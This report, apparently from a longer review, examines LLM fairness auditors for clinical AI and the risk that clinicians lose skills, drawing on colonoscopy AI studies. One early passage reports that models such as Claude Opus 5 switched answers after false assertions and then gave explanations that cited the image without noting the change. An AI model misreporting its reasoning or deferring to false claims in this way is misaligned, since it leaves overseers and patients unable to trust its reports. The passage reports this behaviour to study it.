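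The pilot does not establish that the models trusted radiologists more than tools. The radiologist's claim appeared directly in the conversation, while a model saw the tool's claim only if it used the tool. One model used it in only 8 of 15 cases, and the researchers counted the other 7 as successful resistance to a claim the model had not seen. A fairer test would also present a tool's claim as a plain sentence in the conversation and let the model request a radiologist's opinion. Roy and colleagues planned to use 251 cases but stopped at 20, so the percentages are rough.

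Claude Opus 5's resistance to the tool was also less impressive than it looks, because the model seems to have largely ignored the tool. In 16 of 18 cases, it gave the same answer whether the tool's finding was true or false. The dermatologists in Küper's experiment also largely ignored their AI.

When models wrongly changed an answer, they almost never mentioned any conflict in their explanations. In one case, Claude Opus 5 first wrote that both sides of the diaphragm had a normal dome shape. After it was given the false statement, it described the lungs as over-expanded, with the dome shape lost, and cited the image as its evidence. A hospital using an AI reviewer should save the reviewer's answer before showing it anyone else's opinion, because the final explanation may give no sign that the answer changed.

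Claude Haiku 4.5 made errors in 9 of 18 cases when told to check the tool's findings against the image, down from 15 of 18 without that instruction, though after correction for multiple comparisons the difference could be due to chance. Nobody has shown that the same deference affects audits of whole models. GPT-6 Astra's audits of the stroke models did not test for this, because the prompts contained no false assurances. An auditor that also reads a vendor's documents might find a claim that the model "performs equally well in all groups". Researchers could plant a false claim of this kind and see whether the auditor still reports the gap between groups.

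### Steps tested and steps only demonstrated

Automated auditors have done well in tests with known answers when the flaw was large, its type was named in advance, and the audited model returned a numerical risk. A script could do the same work once someone had specified the flaw. Software has also used few queries to estimate gaps between groups accurately, but this was outside medicine. GPT-6 Astra did poorly at separating serious problems from trivial ones and at repairing a biased model.

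Research on how well agents choose groups, fairness measures and test conditions has mainly shown that they can make plausible or useful suggestions. Hospitals most lack people qualified to make these choices, which are also the hardest steps to replace with a script. The strongest argument for LLM auditors therefore depends on the abilities that researchers have tested least.

A more convincing test would use clinical models with real patients' outcomes. Researchers would plant flaws of several sizes, including a badly chosen prediction target such as cost, without telling the auditors which kinds to expect. They would also include enough clean models to measure false alarms, and compare the automated auditor with a qualified human team working on the same models.

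## Whether expertise survives automated first review

A hospital that relies on people to catch an automated auditor's mistakes needs people who still know how to audit a model. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*. When a machine takes over most of a job, the operator keeps the parts it can't do and spends the rest of her time watching it. She has to step in when something unusual goes wrong, but she no longer does the everyday work that would keep her in practice. Bainbridge concluded that operators of automated systems need more training than before.

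Deskilling is the loss of an ability through lack of practice. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) cites a survey of US health-care workers in which 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses worried about losing skills by relying too much on AI. Most of the direct evidence on whether this happens comes from one procedure.

### Colonoscopy with the AI switched off

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera on a flexible tube and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

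Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced software in late 2021 to mark suspected growths on the screen. A trial at the centres switched the software on or off by date, so the same doctors worked without it on some days. The 19 doctors had an average of nearly 28 years' experience. They found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) in the three months before the software arrived, and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) on days when it was off in the three months after. This is a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

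The study did not randomise patients between the two periods. The later patients were younger, which lowers the expected rate, and more of them were men, which raises it. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex, but they did not know the reason for the examination in more than a third of patients.

The caseload changed too. The centres performed 1,382 of these colonoscopies in the second period, including those with the software on. Venet Osmani, quoted in Science Media Centre España's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), suggests that busier, more tired doctors may have found less. However, the figures cover only diagnostic examinations. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity for people on their waiting lists, so the doctors may have been no busier overall, although they were probably seeing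 different patients. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, notes that the study lacks withdrawal times (how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel as they drew the tube out), which would have shown whether they were rushing.

The fall was also uneven across centres and doctors. The published counts give falls of about 12, 8, 4 and 1 points at the four centres. The largest falls came at the centres with the highest starting rates, so part of the fall there may be a return to normal after an unusually good quarter. The five women among the 19 doctors account for about two thirds of the shortfall. The men's rate fell by only 2.9 points, which could be chance.

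Two later studies did not find the same decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The study counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm, so the Norwegian and Polish percentages in the table are not directly comparable.

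| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian group changed significantly between the first phase and the last, but the result is compatible with a fall of about 5 points among the experienced doctors. A loss confined to small growths could also have gone undetected. That possibility matters because the Polish doctors found advanced adenomas, the most dangerous kind, about as often as before.

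Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish decline was temporary. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had given it up completely. But Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, studied a Japanese centre that had the software in half of its rooms for three years, and detection in the other rooms did not decline. Three years of extra experience could have hidden some loss of skill.

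A letter about the Japanese study, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), points out that doctors found more than twice as many invasive cancers in the rooms without AI. The letter suggests that the software distracts doctors with trivial growths. Distraction could explain the whole difference only if doctors using AI missed more than half of the cancers they would otherwise find, which is hard to believe. A difference between the patients seems at least as likely an explanation.

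A hospital also has to count the gain in detection while the software is on. GI & Hepatology News' *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds* describes a study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies at US veterans' hospitals, some of which were randomly assigned to receive the software. Adenoma detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at hospitals that got it and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at the others, a net gain of about 5 points. That figure already includes any loss of skill that affected examinations with AI. If the gain is 5 points with the software on and the loss is 6 points with it off, a hospital finds adenomas in more patients overall when it uses the software in more than 55% of examinations, although patients examined without it are still worse off than before.

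### Losing a skill, never learning it and not using it

Suppose a radiologist marks a mammogram as clear, though it shows a cancer, because the software marked it clear first. If she would have found the cancer with the software off, she deferred to a wrong output but still has the skill. If she could have found it five years ago but can't now, she has lost the skill. If she trained with the software and could never have found it, she never learned the skill.

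The doctors in the Polish study had no AI markings to defer to, so deference can't explain the result, but they may have searched less carefully. Osmani doubts that people with so much experience could lose a skill in three months, and thinks they may have changed their habits. Budzyń and colleagues themselves suggest that doctors used to AI become less motivated and focused without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance across the screen when the software was on. A formal test of the same doctors without AI could help distinguish lost skill from less careful searching, since doctors who had only stopped looking carefully should do about as well as ever. *Augmentation or erosion?* found only one piece of direct evidence of skill loss, *Endoscopist deskilling risk*, and rates it as an early signal.

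Some loss of skill may not matter. In a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that when a tool reliably takes over one task, doctors move their attention to others. A doctor who puts less effort into scanning each frame may put more into exposing the whole lining of the bowel. They consider this shift unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the automation is absent or misleading.

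Tanner (2026), in *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, reports a similar view from Nabil Chehade, a surgeon. Chehade once worried that colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open the abdomen when complications arose. Fifteen or 20 years later, he says, they no longer need to, because the newer techniques can deal with many of those complications. The comparison is reassuring only where the technology also handles its own failures. A hospital that relies on doctors to notice the software's mistakes still needs doctors with the skill to do so.

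The case for concern is stronger for trainees. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *专家警示医学生过度依赖AI* (2026), summarises an article by Simar Bajaj, a medical student, and Joseph Sakran, a trauma surgeon. They argue that doctors who have forgotten how to reason may recover the skill, but those who never learned it may not be able to acquire it. Trainees used to struggle to list the possible diagnoses and learned from the embarrassment of leaving some out, but a chatbot can now give them a nearly complete list. The physician Rachael Bedard says in The Straits Times' *AI made me a better doctor. It may be making doctors-in-training worse* (2026) that AI helps her with facts, but that she had mastered the rest of a doctor's work before she began using it.

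The Norwegian trial offers limited reassurance. Its less experienced doctors did no worse after using AI than before, though they also gained little lasting skill from it. Each had already done at least 100 colonoscopies, so the trial can't show what happens to someone who learns with AI markings on the screen from the first day.

### What experts add to a fairness audit

Examining a bowel and reviewing a fairness audit require different skills, so the colonoscopy findings are only suggestive for audits. What a hospital could lose depends on what its experts contribute to an audit beyond calculating the gaps between groups.

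Mahamadou, Gichoya and Trotsyuk (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness Beyond Legally Protected Groups and When Group Labels Are Unknown*, reviewed 73 papers on fairness in medical AI. Ninety per cent compared groups by demographic traits such as sex, race or age, while 19% used socioeconomic traits and 14% clinical ones. They also drew on interviews with 28 patients, clinicians and developers about who might be harmed more than others by three tools under consideration at Stanford. From the answers they identified 11 groups, six defined by clinical traits and two by socioeconomic ones.

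One tool predicts which blood tests will come back unchanged, so that doctors can skip them. A clinician worried about patients who had recently bled from the gut and were restarting a blood thinner. Their haemoglobin might have been stable for days, making another test look pointless, but doctors want to keep checking it when the blood thinner is restarted. Another tool checks electrocardiograms for signs of a rare thickening of the heart muscle. One of its developers warned that a pattern suggesting the disease in most people can be normal in young Black athletes. An audit by race alone could miss this, because athletes would be a small share of the Black patients.

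For a tool that predicts hospital readmission, patients and a clinician named people with limited English, a group that none of the 73 papers had examined. These patients may return because they could not follow their discharge instructions, even if their illness was under control. Hospitals often don't record language or unstable housing reliably, so an automated auditor working from the records could not calculate the gap for these groups even if asked.

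For most of the 11 groups, disparities are suspected but haven't been measured. A developer of the readmission tool reported that earlier versions had performed worse for patients with diabetes, mental illness, frailty or weakened immunity, but nobody tested the other groups. The researchers also didn't ask an LLM for its own list. It might well have named dialysis patients, whose blood results fluctuate, or people with limited English. Until someone makes that comparison, the interviews show that experts and patients can add useful groups to the standard list, but they don't show that only experts and patients can do so.

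Experts can also question why a model behaves as it does. Bennett, Cole-Lewis and colleagues propose in *Interdisciplinary Expertise to Advance Equitable Explainable AI* (2024) that panels from several disciplines examine explanations of a model's predictions. Courtney Lyles, one of the group, describes such a panel in UC Davis Health's *Why human review is key to the success of AI* (2026), with experts in medicine, epidemiology, behavioural science, engineering and data science. When an explanation reveals a pattern, the experts ask whether it could come from differences in the dataset, the way patients interact with medical devices, or social conditions rather than disease. Lyles also recommends including patient advocates and community members.

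Explanations did little to help clinicians judging one patient at a time with a biased model. A panel has a better chance because it can look for patterns across many cases and has more than a few minutes. But a panel can also agree on a plausible explanation that is wrong. Bennett and colleagues present the discussions as a source of hypotheses and further research, so someone still has to test the panel's explanation on data.

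### Freed for judgement or left with a list

Automation should give experts more time for this kind of work. A hospital's one qualified reviewer might spend most of her week extracting data and calculating confidence intervals, neither of which requires knowledge of patients. If software did those tasks, she could interview the nurses who use the model or question whether its prediction target makes sense.

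The reviewer might just as easily spend the time on the software's output. GPT-6 Astra listed about 17 problems in an average audit of a stroke model with no planted flaw. A hospital that audited 30 such models each quarter would receive about 510 items. Reviewing them at ten minutes each would take 85 hours, mostly spent dismissing trivial effects. The reviewer would have good reason to start skimming, and a manager who sees how quickly she gets through the list may give her more models.

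It is also hard to know in advance which part of the work builds expertise. The auditors of the hip-fracture software discovered its weakness with abnormal bones by reading through its errors, which is slow and repetitive work. An organisation looking for tasks to automate would probably automate this reading early. The reviewer would then receive a table of subgroups without having seen the cases that might have suggested a different one. This is the same problem that Bainbridge described. Calculating confidence intervals by hand probably teaches much less, so hospitals could automate it with little risk to expertise.

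### Ways of dividing the work

One arrangement, the program check that Liu and Yang suggest, would cut the 510 items to about 200 at the failure rate in their experiment. A reviewer has more reason to take each item seriously when the list is shorter and a larger share of it is real problems.

However, a program can check only some kinds of claims. It could not judge 43 of GPT-6 Astra's 1,132 reports, because they said that a factor not on the program's list of established risks worked in the wrong direction. A hospital should pass such reports to a person with medical knowledge instead of discarding them. The program also can't catch problems that the auditor never reported, and reviewers may assume that a report that passed is important, or that an empty list proves the model is fair.

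In a second arrangement, experts write down the likely harms and the subgroups that matter before they see the automated report. In trials with individual patients, answering before they saw the advice only partly protected clinicians from wrong advice. This approach may help more with audits, where the main danger is an omission. If the experts have listed dialysis patients and the report doesn't mention them, anyone who compares the two can see the gap. The process need not take long. At Stanford, the individual interviews lasted 30 minutes to an hour and the two patient groups an hour each, so the conversations about all three tools took at most 22 hours.

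Neither arrangement gives reviewers practice at a complete audit. A hospital could provide that practice by having them audit a few models each year without seeing the automated report. Bajaj and Sakran similarly propose that trainees regularly work through cases without AI, much as the US aviation regulator advises pilots to fly by hand from time to time. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend periods of work or simulation with the AI off, and separate measurements of performance with and without it.

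Unaided audits would also help a hospital estimate how many problems it is missing. If people and software search the same model independently,

estimated total = (found by people × found by software) / found by both

Suppose people find 8 real problems, the software finds 10, and 6 appear on both lists. The estimated total is about 13, and the two lists together contain 12, so roughly one problem remains undiscovered. The estimate will be too low if people and software tend to find the same easy problems and miss the same hard ones. It is invalid if the people have already read the software's report. The main objection is that a hospital short of reviewers would be using them to repeat work. The hospital could limit the repetition by reserving these separate reviews for the models whose errors would do the most harm.

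### A trial of audit reviewers

The case for these arrangements relies largely on inference from experiments on decisions about individual patients, because a program, not a person, judged the audit reports in Liu and Yang's experiment. People reviewing an audit might do better than clinicians because they have more time and can ask for further analysis. They might do worse because no single patient can contradict the report and a committee shares responsibility for approving it.

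A trial could test this by planting errors in the audit reports. Researchers would recruit people who review AI for hospitals and give them access to the data and model behind each of 12 reports. Four reports would omit a serious gap between groups, two would describe a gap that doesn't exist, and six would be sound. One group of reviewers would receive the full reports with no extra steps. A second would list harms and subgroups before reading the reports, and a third would see only the items that had passed a program's check. A fourth would audit the same models without reports, to show how many flaws reviewers find unaided.

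The main outcome would be the share of omitted gaps that reviewers found. Researchers would also count how many false gaps reviewers accepted and how many true ones they rejected, since a reviewer who distrusts everything would also catch the false gaps. To detect a rise from 30% to 50% in the share of omissions found, the trial would need about 90 independent judgements per group. But each reviewer would make four judgements, which are likely to resemble each other. A correlation of 0.2 would raise the requirement to about 150 judgements per group, or nearly 40 reviewers. The trial would need about 150 reviewers in all, so several hospital networks would have to take part.

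A single session can measure reviewers' deference to automation but not their loss of expertise. To measure that loss, researchers would test every reviewer without automation, then randomly assign them to two groups for a year. One group would start every audit from an automated report, and the other would do every fourth audit unaided. A second test without automation at the end would show whether the unaided audits had preserved skill. Analysing newly hired reviewers separately would help show whether people can learn to audit a model when software always does the first review.
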